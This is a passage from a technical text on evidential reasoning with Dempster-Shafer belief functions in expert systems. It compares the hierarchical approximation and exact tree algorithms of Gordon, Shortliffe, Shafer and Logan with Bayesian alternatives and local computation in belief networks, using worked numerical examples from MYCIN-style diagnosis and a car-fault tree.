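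Gordon and Shortliffe replied that Barnett had misunderstood the program. MYCIN creates a separate record for each organism in the patient and asks about the identity of each one. "Organism 1 is *Pseudomonas*" and "organism 1 is *Klebsiella*" can't both be true, so the possible identities of organism 1 form a proper frame, and those of organism 2 form another. Some of MYCIN's questions, such as which drugs a patient is allergic to, do allow several answers, but the user normally knows them, so the program rarely has to combine uncertain evidence about them.

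Gordon and Shortliffe's reply is right about how MYCIN represents organisms, and this representation keeps every frame small. But it requires knowing which organism each finding concerns. A culture result usually makes this clear, while a fever could come from either of two infections. Barnett's objection is stronger for a program that has to diagnose a patient's diseases from symptoms, and Gordon and Shortliffe agreed that the condition would be harder to meet in many other expert systems.

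### What the restriction gives up

Gordon and Shortliffe did not implement their scheme in MYCIN, and they acknowledged its main drawback. Dempster-Shafer theory had attracted them because it can represent evidence about categories of organisms, but Barnett's method is fast because it excludes nearly all such evidence. It allows evidence about a group of hypotheses only if the group leaves out exactly one hypothesis.

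A program can't avoid the restriction by splitting evidence about a group into evidence about its members. Suppose a frame contains three gram-negative organisms, *Pseudomonas*, *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and two gram-positive ones, *Staphylococcus* and *Streptococcus*. A smear supports the gram-negative group to degree 0.6. Under Barnett's restriction, an expert might enter this as evidence of 0.6 against each gram-positive organism. Dempster's rule would treat the one smear as two independent findings, and the belief in the gram-negative group would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. No single value entered against both organisms gives the correct belief and the correct plausibilities. Raising both numbers to 0.775, for example, would restore the belief to 0.6 but lower the plausibility of *Streptococcus* from 0.4 to 0.225.

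MYCIN's rules represented evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gram-negative bacteria, as a list of organisms with a different certainty factor for each. Gordon and Shortliffe admitted that these factors were based "more on guesswork than on solid data", since the evidence supported the family rather than particular organisms. Doctors often choose a treatment at the family level too. They may be fairly sure that a patient has an intestinal bacterium, and know which drugs to give, without knowing the species.

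Barnett wrote that the restriction would not be valid in most fields and called for methods with less restrictive assumptions. Gordon and Shortliffe wanted to reorganise MYCIN's knowledge so that rules could refer to families of organisms as well as single species. They expected computation to grow exponentially if they did, unless someone modified the theory or found a less severe restriction on the evidence.

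## Evidence about categories arranged in a tree

Gordon and Shortliffe proposed a looser restriction in their 1985 paper, *A Method for Managing Evidential Reasoning in a Hierarchical Hypothesis Space*. They allowed evidence for or against any category in a tree of diseases, but not evidence about other groups of diseases, because diagnostic findings usually concern the categories and subcategories into which doctors already sort diseases.

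The jaundice frame has a small tree of this kind. The whole frame divides into {hep, cirr} and {gall, pan}, and each pair divides into its two diseases. The tree has seven nodes, while the frame has 15 non-empty subsets.

The gap widens quickly on larger frames. If every category divides into at least two parts, a tree over n hypotheses has at most 2n − 1 nodes. These are the n single hypotheses and at most n − 1 larger categories, because each larger category joins at least two groups into one. A tree over Pathfinder's 51 diseases therefore has at most 101 nodes. Apart from the whole frame, evidence could then concern at most 100 categories and their complements, instead of 2 × 10^15 sets.

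### Why the combined evidence can leave the tree

Evidence in favour of categories is easy to combine. Any two categories in a tree are either nested or disjoint, so their intersection is either the smaller one or the empty set. A program therefore needs masses only for sets in the tree, no matter how many supporting findings it combines.

Evidence against categories does create new sets. If one reliable finding counts against hepatitis and another against gallstone, the cause must be cirrhosis or pancreatic cancer, and {cirr, pan} is neither a category in the tree nor the complement of one. With a finding against each of n diseases, every non-empty subset can become focal, as in the earlier example that gave equal mass to all of them. Each of those findings concerns a node of the tree, so limiting the evidence to the tree does not by itself prevent exponential growth in the number of focal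 sets.

### Gordon and Shortliffe's approximation

Gordon and Shortliffe concluded that exact combination was impractical and proposed an approximation:

1. For each category, pool the findings that support it and, separately, the findings against it.
2. Combine all the supporting evidence by Dempster's rule.
3. Add the evidence against categories one category at a time, working down from the top of the tree. Whenever an intersection is not in the tree, move its mass to the smallest category that contains it.

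The first two steps are exact. The third keeps the number of focal sets at or below the number of nodes, but it discards some evidence. The result can also depend on the order in which the program adds the negative evidence. Gordon and Shortliffe conjectured that working down the tree would give a good approximation.

Glenn Shafer and Roger Logan tested the conjecture in a 1987 article, which Yager and Liu reprint. They found the approximation usually very good when they drew degrees of support at random from a uniform distribution, but they also constructed a case in which it fails badly. The frame has three diseases, f, g and h, and {f, g} is the tree's only category besides the single diseases. One finding supports {f, g} to degree 0.8, another counts against f to degree 0.99, and a third counts against g to degree 0.99. The table gives the final masses.

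| Set | Dempster's rule | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| {f} | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| {g} | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| {h} | 0.908 | 0 |
| {f, g} | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| {f, h} | 0.009 | not in the tree |
| {g, h} | 0.009 | not in the tree |
| Whole frame | 0.0001 | 0.926 |

Under Dempster's rule, the strong evidence against f and g outweighs the weaker evidence for the pair, which leaves h as the likely diagnosis. The approximation assigns no belief to h. The evidence against f supports {g, h}, and the smallest category that contains {g, h} is the whole frame. Moving the mass there erases the evidence against f before it can be combined with the evidence against g to support h.

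The problem, which Shafer and Logan describe as one of highly conflicting evidence, can also arise with no conflict. Suppose the only evidence is three findings, one against hepatitis, one against gallstone and one against pancreatic cancer, each to degree 0.9. Dempster's rule gives cirrhosis a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The approximation moves the mass from each finding to the whole frame, so cirrhosis has a belief of 0. This is a serious weakness because diagnosis by elimination is common in medicine.

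The scheme also doesn't compute beliefs for the complements of categories. The plausibility of a category is 1 minus the belief in its complement, so the scheme doesn't give plausibilities either. A doctor would see how strongly the evidence supports a disease but not how strongly it counts against it.

### An exact method

Shafer and Logan showed that the approximation was unnecessary. Their algorithm calculates the exact belief and plausibility of every category in the tree without listing the focal sets, and its running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

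The algorithm depends on the limited effect that evidence below a category can have on the rest of the tree. Take the category "battery fault", whose two members are "battery weak" and "connections faulty". Evidence for a weak battery supports a set inside the category, and evidence against a weak battery supports a set that contains everything outside the category. Intersecting such sets always produces another set of one of these two kinds. For the rest of the tree, the evidence can therefore only establish a battery fault, rule one out, or leave the question open. Two numbers, the belief for the category and the belief against it, are enough to pass on this information.

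Evidence from elsewhere in the tree affects the members of a category only by making the whole category more or less credible. A program can therefore work on one family at a time, meaning a category and its immediate subdivisions.

The battery comes from an example by Shenoy and Shafer, in *Propagating Belief Functions with Local Computations* (1986), who describe the algorithm from Shafer and Logan's earlier working paper. A motorist's car will not start, and exactly one fault is responsible. The tree has nine possible faults and 13 nodes, including the whole frame:

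- Fuel system
- Starting system
  - Battery
    - Battery weak
    - Connections faulty
  - Transmission not in park or neutral
  - Switches
    - Ignition switch
    - Starter relay
    - Some other switch
  - Some other part of the starting system
- Some other system

Suppose the motorist has four findings, with degrees of support made up for illustration. The fuel gauge is near empty, which supports a fuel fault to degree 0.5. The headlights are dim, which supports a battery fault to degree 0.8. The ignition key feels loose, which supports a faulty ignition switch to degree 0.5. The battery connections look clean and tight, which counts against faulty connections to degree 0.75.

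#### The upward pass

The program starts with the lowest families and works up. For each member i of a family, let Lᵢ⁺ and Lᵢ⁻ be the beliefs for and against it from its own evidence and everything below it. Barnett's formulas then give the beliefs that the members pass up to their category:

- K = 1 / (1 + Σ Lᵢ⁺/(1 − Lᵢ⁺))
- belief for the category = 1 − K
- belief against the category = K × Π Lᵢ⁻/(1 − Lᵢ⁺)

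If the category has evidence of its own, the program combines it with the evidence from below. For two pairs of beliefs, (x⁺, x⁻) and (y⁺, y⁻), Dempster's rule gives:

- D = 1 − x⁺y⁻ − x⁻y⁺
- combined belief for = 1 − (1 − x⁺)(1 − y⁺)/D
- combined belief against = 1 − (1 − x⁻)(1 − y⁻)/D

These formulas assume that no evidence is completely conclusive, since a belief of 1 would mean dividing by zero.

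In the car example, the loose key gives the switches a belief of 0.5. The clean connections are not evidence for or against a fault in the battery as a whole, because the battery could still be weak, so its belief remains the 0.8 from its own finding. For the starting system, K = 1/(1 + 0.8/0.2 + 0.5/0.5) = 1/6, so the belief is 1 − K = 5/6, or 0.833. This belief comes from two findings about different parts of the starting system, since no finding concerns the system directly.

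#### The downward pass

The program next works out what the evidence outside each node implies about that node. Let U⁺ and U⁻ be the beliefs for and against a category from its own evidence and everything outside it. For one member of the category, with sums and products over the other members only:

- K = 1 / (1 + Σ Lᵢ⁺/(1 − Lᵢ⁺) + U⁻/(1 − U⁻))
- belief against the member = 1 − K
- belief for the member = K × Π Lᵢ⁻/(1 − Lᵢ⁺) × U⁺/(1 − U⁻)

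At the top of the tree, U⁺ is 1 and U⁻ is 0, because the fault is certainly somewhere in the frame.

The fuel gauge gives a belief of 0.5 against the starting system. For the battery, the program adds the evidence for a switch fault, so K = 1/(1 + 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.5) = 1/3 and the belief against the battery is 0.667. Combining this with the dim headlights gives U⁺ = 0.571 and U⁻ = 0.286.

The evidence about the connections now becomes useful. For a weak battery, K is 0.714 and the belief is 0.714 × 0.75 × 0.571/0.714 = 0.429. This belief comes entirely from elimination, because the fault is probably in the battery and probably not in the connections.

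#### The final totals

At each node, the program uses the formula for two pairs to combine the beliefs from the upward and downward passes. For each pass, the table lists the belief for the node, then the belief against it.

| Node | Own evidence and below | Outside evidence | Total belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel system | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.833 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Starting system | 0.833, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
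| Battery | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| Battery weak | 0, 0 | 0.429, 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Connections faulty | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.286 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Switches | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.833 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Ignition switch | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.833 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

Direct combination gives the same results. The findings about the fuel, the battery and the ignition switch contradict one another, so at most one of them can be good, and 0.35 of the product mass remains. The dim headlights and clean connections are both good, and the other two findings are not, in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the product mass. The belief in a weak battery is therefore 0.15/0.35, or 0.429.

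Shenoy and Shafer store six pairs of beliefs at each node:

- its own evidence
- the evidence from below
- those two combined
- the outside evidence
- the outside evidence combined with the node's own
- the total

This makes 12 numbers per node. If memory is short, a program can store only the node's own evidence, the evidence from below and the outside evidence, and recalculate the rest as needed. For 51 diseases, storing all 12 numbers for every node below the top of the tree takes at most 1,200 numbers, or 9.6 kilobytes.

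### What the exact method costs

The computation for each family depends on its number of branches, not on the size of the tree. Shafer and Logan counted operations in a Lisp program, on trees with up to 30,000 families and up to five branches per family. They counted each number that goes into a calculation as one operation, so adding three numbers counts as three. A family with f branches took about 158 + 44f operations, and this formula explained 99.8% of the variation.

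A tree over 51 diseases with two branches per family has 50 families, so it needs about 12,300 operations, which take about 12 microseconds at a billion per second. Trees with more branches per family have fewer intermediate categories, so they need fewer operations for each single hypothesis. The number falls from about 246 with two branches to about 95 with five.

Most of the saving comes from dividing the problem into families rather than from Barnett's formulas. Without the formulas, the cost would be exponential in the number of branches per family but still proportional to the number of families, which would be manageable if no family had more than three or four branches. Dividing the problem into families also allows more complicated evidence, such as a finding that supports "battery or switches". Barnett's formulas don't apply to a family with such evidence, but the program can combine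 the evidence directly within that family.

The approximation introduced errors and was not much faster than the exact algorithm. In every tree that Shafer and Logan checked, it reduced the number of operations, but by no more than half.

A program can also skip much of the downward pass. A subcategory cannot have more belief than the category that contains it, so the program need not look below a category with very little belief. If the user wants only categories with a belief above 0.5, the program follows a single path, since two disjoint categories can't both exceed 0.5. In the car example, it would go from the starting system to the battery and stop there.

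The method calculates only part of the belief function. It can find the belief in any union of members of one family, such as "battery or switches", but not in sets that cut across families, such as "battery weak or ignition switch faulty". Shafer and Logan had criticised Gordon and Shortliffe's scheme for giving no belief to a set of this kind, but acknowledged that their own algorithm didn't help with it either. A mechanic choosing a part to replace may never need such a belief, but a doctor choosing a drug might, if the drug treats diseases from different branches.

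### Pearl's Bayesian reply

Pearl answered Gordon and Shortliffe in a 1986 article, *On Evidential Reasoning in a Hierarchy of Hypotheses*. He argued that a Bayesian program could also take evidence at any level of a tree by converting it into a likelihood ratio for the category. The program then divides the category's new probability among its members in proportion to their current probabilities, as in the Bayesian treatment of the jaundice case.

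*A Reasoning Model Based on an Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 1986) gives an example with four hypotheses. Their prior probabilities are 0.1 for a, 0.4 for b, and 0.25 each for c and d. A finding raises the probability of {a, b} from 0.5 to 0.9, which is a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. Multiplying a and b by 9 gives weights of 0.9, 3.6, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing these by their sum, 5, gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.72, 0.05 and 0.05. b is still four times as probable as a.

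If another finding were definitely present, it would raise the probability of a from 0.1 to 0.67, but the probability that it is present is only 0.3. Yen calculates that this is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 to 1 for a. The table compares the Bayesian results with the intervals from Yen's method, which leaves the mass on {a, b} undivided.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After the first finding | After both findings | Yen's interval after both |
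|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.424 | 0.314 to 0.861 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.506 | 0.069 to 0.616 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0 to 0.070 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0 to 0.070 |

The Bayesian program ranks b above a, but Yen considers the two impossible to rank because their intervals overlap so much. Yen objects that the Bayesian figures are much more precise than what is known. The first finding supports the group {a, b}, but the program turns this support into 0.18 for a and 0.72 for b, discarding the range of possible values.

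Whether this objection succeeds depends on what it means for a finding not to distinguish between a and b. If it means the finding is equally probable under both, Bayes' theorem keeps their odds at 4 to 1. The extra precision then comes from the prior, and someone who accepts the prior has no reason to reject the result. If it means nobody knows how probable the finding is under each, the odds could have moved either way. The probability of a after the first finding could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so 0.18 is too precise.

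Medical knowledge often fits the second description. An expert may know that a symptom points to a category of disease without knowing how often it occurs in each subtype. But Yen's model still relies on an assumption similar to that of equal probability whenever two findings combine to support a smaller group than either supports alone.

Pearl's scheme still has a small advantage in computing time. For 51 diseases, a Bayesian program could pool the likelihood ratios at each node and multiply them down the tree in a few hundred operations, compared with about 12,300 for the exact belief-function algorithm. Both are fast enough for any consultation. When the evidence fits a tree, the choice between them therefore depends less on computation than on whether the builders have good priors and whether they want intervals.

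### Yen's model and GERTIS

Yen wanted belief and plausibility to be true lower and upper limits on a probability. He criticised Gordon and Shortliffe for treating MYCIN's certainty factors as masses without formal justification, because the resulting intervals might not contain the probability of the hypothesis.

In Yen's model, an expert states conditional probabilities for groups of hypotheses, such as 0.9 for {a, b} given a finding. Combining these directly by Dempster's rule would count the prior once for every finding. The program therefore divides each mass by the prior probability of its set and rescales the results, which leaves only the change that the finding produced. It combines these changes by Dempster's rule, then multiplies the prior back in.

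For the first finding, the program divides the masses 0.9 and 0.1 by the priors of {a, b} and {c, d}. Both priors are 0.5, so rescaling returns 0.9 and 0.1. For the second finding, the masses are 0.201 on {a}, 0.099 on {b, c, d} and 0.7 on the whole frame. Dividing them by the priors 0.1, 0.9 and 1 and rescaling gives 0.713, 0.039 and 0.248. The weight on {a} rises sharply because the finding supports a hypothesis with a low prior.

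Yen implemented the model in an expert system for rheumatic diseases, and in 1989 published an article on GERTIS, a system for diagnosing hypotheses arranged in a hierarchy. The approach suits the medical problem because a symptom may support rheumatoid arthritis without helping to distinguish its two subclasses, seropositive and seronegative.

The 1986 paper reports neither diagnostic accuracy nor running times, so it shows that someone could build such a system but not that it gave better advice than a Bayesian one. The model was also limited for rule-based systems because it needed prior probabilities, which a doctor may not have, and because Yen had not yet worked out how to handle the chains of reasoning that MYCIN's rules required.

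### When the evidence almost fits a tree

Shafer and Logan's algorithm requires a tree, but findings from several sources may not come with one. Pinto Prieto gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a collection of findings has a hierarchical structure.

It is easy to check whether findings fit a tree. A program can pick any hypothesis and, for each finding, take either the finding's set or its complement, whichever excludes that hypothesis. The findings fit a tree exactly when every two of the resulting sets are nested or disjoint. In the jaundice case, the findings concerned {hep, cirr}, {cirr, gall, pan} and {hep}. If the program picks pancreatic cancer, the resulting sets are {hep, cirr}, {hep} and {hep}, which are all nested. With a further finding for {hep, gall}, the findings would no longer fit a tree, because this set overlaps {hep, cirr} and neither contains the other.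 For 200 findings, the program would need to compare only 19,900 pairs.

When findings do not fit a tree, removing some of them can make the rest fit. Pinto Prieto's dissertation shows that finding the smallest number to remove is NP-hard but fixed-parameter tractable in that number, so the time may grow exponentially with the number removed but grows only polynomially with the size of the evidence. The dissertation also extends Shafer and Logan's algorithm to arbitrary sets, and the extended algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in a measure of how far the evidence departs from a hierarchy.

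The computation can still be manageable when only a few findings do not fit the tree. Suppose there are ten such findings. Each either applies or does not, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 cases. In each case, the findings that apply rule out some hypotheses, and the remaining hypotheses still form a tree. A program could run the tree algorithm once per case and average the results, weighting each case by its probability and by the share of its mass that remains after conflict is removed. For 51 diseases, this would take roughly 13 million operations, or about a hundredth of a second. With 40 such findings, it would take more than 10^16 operations, or about five months.

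## Splitting a large problem into small connected frames

The tree algorithm handles a single question, such as which fault has stopped a car. An expert system usually has to handle several questions at once. With ten yes-or-no questions, a joint probability distribution already requires 1,023 free numbers, and a general mass function requires about 1.8 × 10^308.

In the 1980s, researchers found a way to avoid both figures. If each piece of knowledge connects only a few variables, a program can work on small groups of variables and pass summaries between them. Pearl developed this idea, called local computation, for probabilities. Shenoy and Shafer, who credit him with the idea, extended it to belief functions.

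### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, usually from causes to effects, without forming a cycle. The variables with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables.

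The tables can be small because of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if learning the value of one doesn't change the probability of the other when we already know the third.

Suppose a nurse records whether a patient has a fever on each of ten days. Today's fever depends on yesterday's, but once we know yesterday's, the earlier days make no difference. Day 1 needs one probability. Each of the other nine days needs two probabilities of fever, one if the patient had a fever the day before and one if not. That makes 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers, compared with 1,023 for a full joint distribution over the ten days.

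The calculations stay small too. If the probability of fever is 0.3 on day 1, 0.9 after a day with fever and 0.2 after a day without, then the probability for day 2 is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and for day 3 it is 0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.487. Reaching day 10 takes 18 multiplications, and the program doesn't have to list the 1,024 possible ten-day records.

Evidence can also travel backwards, as likelihoods. Suppose the nurse's only entry is a fever on day 3. This entry has a probability of 0.9 if the patient had a fever on day 2 and 0.2 otherwise. Its likelihood is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 if the patient had a fever on day 1, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 otherwise. Multiplying these by the priors 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.249 and 0.238, which sum to 0.487, so the probability of a fever on day 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.249/0.487, or 0.511.

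### Passing belief functions between groups

Shenoy and Shafer use a tree in which each node is a small frame, such as the combined answers to two or three questions. A node stores the belief function from its own evidence and the latest message from each neighbour. Each message is itself a belief function:

- message from i to j = (evidence at i ⊕ messages to i from all its neighbours except j), projected onto what i and j share
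- result at i = evidence at i ⊕ messages to i from all its neighbours

Projecting means dropping the variables that the neighbour doesn't have. Each focal set shrinks to the values it allows for the remaining variables, and if two focal sets become the same, their masses are added together.

*On the Conversion of Rule Bases into Belief Networks* (Wang and Valtorta, 1992) gives a rule that a long history of heavy smoking supports bronchitis to degree 0.65. As a mass function, the rule puts 0.65 on the combinations in which the patient either is not a heavy smoker or has bronchitis, and 0.35 on the whole frame. Suppose a second, made-up rule is that bronchitis supports breathlessness to degree 0.8. If all three variables are yes-or-no, the joint frame has eight members and a general mass function on it has 254 free numbers. If the variables are split into two groups, {smoking, bronchitis} and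 {bronchitis, breathlessness}, a mass function on each group has at most 14.

Suppose the patient's records support heavy smoking to degree 0.9. In the first group, the records and the rule are both reliable with probability 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and the patient then has bronchitis. In all other cases, bronchitis remains possible but unproven. The message to the second group is therefore a mass of 0.585 on bronchitis and 0.415 on "yes or no". The belief in breathlessness is 0.585 × 0.8 = 0.468.

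If the doctor then finds that the patient is not breathless, the second group returns a message with a mass of 0.8 against bronchitis. In the first group, this conflicts with the 0.585 in favour, and the belief in bronchitis falls to 0.585 × 0.2/0.532 = 0.220. The message leaves out the 0.585, which came from the first group, because including it would count the smoking record twice.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation* (2013, written in the late 1980s), also by Shenoy and Shafer, shows that the same two formulas work for probabilities. Multiplying tables replaces Dempster's rule, and summing over the dropped variables replaces projection. If we want the combination of G and H only for G's variables, we can project H onto the variables it shares with G before combining. Both methods rely on this property, so the program never has to build the joint frame.

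Local computation also saves work when the evidence changes. *An Efficient Implementation of Belief Function Propagation* (2013) describes a program that reuses earlier messages when someone revises a belief function. The program also applies Dempster's rule fewer times, which made it much faster than MacEvidence, an existing program.

### When the answers are exact

The bodies of evidence must be independent, as Dempster's rule always requires, and each must concern variables within a single group. The tree must also satisfy what Shenoy and Shafer call qualitative conditional independence. Once we know the true answer at a node, any answer still possible on one side of it must be compatible with any answer still possible on the other. The condition concerns only which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. If the joint frame contains every combination of values, the tree satisfies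 the condition when any variable shared by two groups also appears in every group on the path between them.

A third rule, that heavy smoking causes breathlessness directly, would break this condition. Suppose the groups are in a line: {smoking, bronchitis}, {bronchitis, breathlessness}, {smoking, breathlessness}. Smoking appears at both ends but not in the middle, so the messages can't carry information about smoking from the first group to the last. The program has to merge them into one group with all three variables.

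A loop of ten variables can be split into eight groups of three instead of merged into one group of ten: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and so on up to {1, 9, 10}. But a densely connected problem can force many variables into the same group. The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest groups, and finding the arrangement that keeps them smallest is a hard problem. As a rule of thumb, Shenoy (2025), in the lecture *Graphical Belief Function Models*, recommends removing at each step the variable whose removal requires combining evidence on the smallest frame.

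### What a group costs

A full table for a group of w yes-or-no variables has 2^w entries for probabilities and 2^(2^w) for a general mass function. *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data* (2018) describes this difference in its account of Shenoy and Shafer's method.

The table compares full tables for one group, at 8 bytes per number. The operation counts are for combining two such tables, using the fast Möbius transform for belief functions. They exclude rescaling.

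| Variables in the group | Probability: entries | Probability: operations | Mass function: slots | Mass function: memory | Mass function: operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 128 bytes | 112 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 256 | 2 kilobytes | 3,328 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 | 524 kilobytes | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 34 gigabytes | 210 billion |

This difference hardly matters for the ten-day fever chain. Each pair of successive days needs at most 14 free masses, so the nine pairs need at most 126, and day 1 adds two. The difference matters for larger groups, because general mass functions become impractical at about five variables, while a probability table for 20 variables has only about a million entries.

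Rules usually need far fewer focal sets than a general mass function can have. A rule with one conclusion has two focal sets, however many variables it mentions, so four such rules about five variables give at most 16 focal sets out of 4.3 billion possible ones. In an example from Shenoy's lecture, a ship's captain wants to predict the arrival delay, which is the sum of the departure and sailing delays. These three variables have 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations of values, so there are 2^72 sets of combinations. The rule that the delays add up has a single focal set, with mass 1, which contains the 12 combinations where the sum is correct.

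Lists of focal sets can stay short even after many combinations. Another of Shenoy's examples is a communication network with 29 nodes in a grid and two outside nodes, A and B. The grid's 44 links each work with probability 0.9, and the links from A and B to the grid each work with probability 0.8. The joint frame has 2^31 members, or about two billion, but the program Belief Function Machine finds that A and B are connected with probability 0.638. Each link puts its mass on "both ends are in the same state", so each focal set produced by combining links corresponds to a division of the nodes into connected clusters. Six nodes have 203 such divisions, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 subsets of their joint frame.

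### Converting a rule base

Wang and Valtorta tried the conversion on XX, an expert system for oil exploration. Its rules resembled MYCIN's but could also support sets of values. To build a Dempster-Shafer network, their program had to combine all the rules about the same variables into one belief function.

One part of the rule base had 88 rules about 18 variables, and converting it took about 30 minutes on a Sun-3 workstation. The nine rules in its largest cluster combined into 640 focal sets on a joint frame of only 20 members. Another cluster, with seven rules about five variables, produced 192 focal sets and took about six minutes.

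Those times are probably due more to the program than to the theory. Building 192 focal sets from seven rules takes fewer than 400 multiplications, so the program spent about a second on each multiplication. Every focal set contained about 100 combinations of five values, and comparing such sets item by item is slow. A program that stored each set as a string of bits could intersect two of them in a few machine instructions.

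Growth in the number of focal sets is a more lasting problem. Some clusters in XX had more than ten rules, and some rules had up to eight conclusions. Combining ten rules with three focal sets each could produce 3^10 = 59,049 focal sets. In a Bayesian network, combining two probability tables on the same 20-member frame always leaves 20 entries.

Converting the rules into a Bayesian network poses a different problem, because the rules don't contain all the necessary probabilities. A Bayesian would read the smoking rule as a probability of 0.65 that a heavy smoker has bronchitis. The network also needs the probability that other patients have bronchitis and the proportion of patients who smoke heavily. The belief-function reading, "not a heavy smoker, or has bronchitis", is a different statement. If 10% of patients smoke heavily and 65% of those have bronchitis, that statement is true of 0.9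 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 96.5% of patients.

Neither conversion would have preserved the original system's answers. When a rule had several uncertain conditions, XX used the lowest belief among them, as MYCIN did. If two conditions have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7 and the rule has a strength of 0.9, XX gives the conclusion a belief of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Exact propagation of belief functions gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the gap widens with more conditions or longer chains of rules.

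Wang and Valtorta saw basically no advantage in a Dempster-Shafer network for rules that concern only single values. They recommended one only when the knowledge forms a sparse network, and noted that rule bases for classification tend to form dense networks.

### One set of rules, several belief functions

A rule base may not determine which belief function to build. *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions* (Black and Laskey, 2013), written in the late 1980s, gives the example of a company that may pay for its researchers to attend a workshop. If the workshop accepts their paper, payment has support of 0.8, and if it rejects the paper, payment has support of 0.5. The current evidence puts 0.3 on acceptance, 0.2 on rejection and 0.5 on "either".

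The committed masses contribute 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 to the belief in payment. The other 0.5 contributes only if both rules hold, because payment then follows whether or not the workshop accepts the paper. But the two rules don't determine how often both hold.

| Assumption | Chance that both rules hold | Belief in payment |
|---|---|---|
| The rules hold together as often as possible | 0.5 | 0.59 |
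| The rules are independent | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| The rules hold together as rarely as possible | 0.3 | 0.49 |

Probabilities involve no such choice. If acceptance has a probability of 0.6, and payment has a probability of 0.8 after acceptance and 0.5 after rejection, the probability of payment is 0.68.

Black and Laskey prefer a belief in payment of 0.59. Each outcome for the paper supports payment to degree at least 0.5, so they think someone who knows nothing about the paper should also have a belief of at least 0.5. Independence would give only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. However, their preferred method works only if the focal sets in each rule are nested. An expert could avoid the assumption by specifying the whole joint mass function, but this may require 14 numbers for a single pair of yes-or-no variables.

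Shenoy's lecture still uses the independence assumption. In one example, 5% of patients who have visited Asia and 1% of other patients have tuberculosis, but nobody knows what proportion have visited. The belief-function method gives an interval of 0.0005 to 0.0595 for tuberculosis, while trying every possible prior for visiting Asia gives 0.01 to 0.05. Shenoy considers the second interval wrong because each trial assumes complete knowledge of the prior.

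However, the probability of tuberculosis is at least 1% for visitors and non-visitors alike, so it's hard to see how not knowing who has visited could lower it to 0.05%. That figure comes from multiplying 0.05 by 0.01, which assumes the two rules are independent. If we assume instead that the rules agree as often as possible, belief functions also give a range of 0.01 to 0.05.

### Bayesian networks can be intractable too

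The formula "(p or q) and (q or r)", used earlier to show that Dempster's rule can count solutions, can also be written as a Bayesian network. Let p, q and r be independent variables that are each true with probability 1/2. Each bracket gets a variable that is true exactly when the bracket is true, and a final variable is true exactly when both brackets are. The final variable is true with probability 5/8, which equals the belief in z under Dempster's rule. Multiplying 5/8 by the eight possible assignments gives the formula's five solutions.

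Exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in the worst case. Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard, and other researchers later showed that some versions of the problem are #P-complete, as is applying Dempster's rule.

The standard algorithm takes time linear in the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth, which is one less than the number of variables in the largest group, under the arrangement that keeps this group smallest. A variable and all its parents must share a group, so a variable with many parents raises the treewidth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no algorithm for arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when the treewidth is unbounded. The proof assumes that checking whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time in the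 worst case. Faster methods may still exist for particular classes of networks.

Memory may also be a limit. Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggest that deterministic exact algorithms need space exponential in the treewidth.

Large groups arise in ordinary applications. *Causal Modelling of Support Interventions for Student Competency Assessment* (2026) describes a network in which each test question depends on several skills. If the skills tested by different questions overlap enough, all the skills end up in one group, and exact inference takes time exponential in their number. With 40 yes-or-no skills, a table for that group would have about 10^12 entries.

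Bayesian updating clearly needs less computation than belief functions on a single frame. Across many connected variables, both can be intractable, but general belief functions become intractable with much smaller groups of variables.

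## Keeping fewer subsets or estimating the answer

Exact methods are fast when the evidence has a suitable form, such as findings about single hypotheses, categories in a tree or a few variables at a time. With other evidence, a program can stay fast by computing an approximate answer, or its builders can limit in advance which sets may have mass.

### A probability distribution in place of a belief function

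Voorbraak proposed a drastic approximation for expert systems. It replaces a mass function with a probability distribution by rescaling the plausibilities of the single hypotheses so that they sum to 1:

p(h) = Pl({h}) / Σ Pl({g}), over all g in the frame

Voorbraak called this the Bayesian approximation. *The intersection probability* (2022) uses a later name, the relative plausibility of singletons.

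The approximation commutes with Dempster's rule, which means that a program can approximate each body of evidence before combining them, or combine them exactly and approximate the result, and get the same distribution. This works because the plausibility of a single hypothesis equals its commonality, and Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities:

Pl₁₂({h}) = K × Pl₁({h}) × Pl₂({h})

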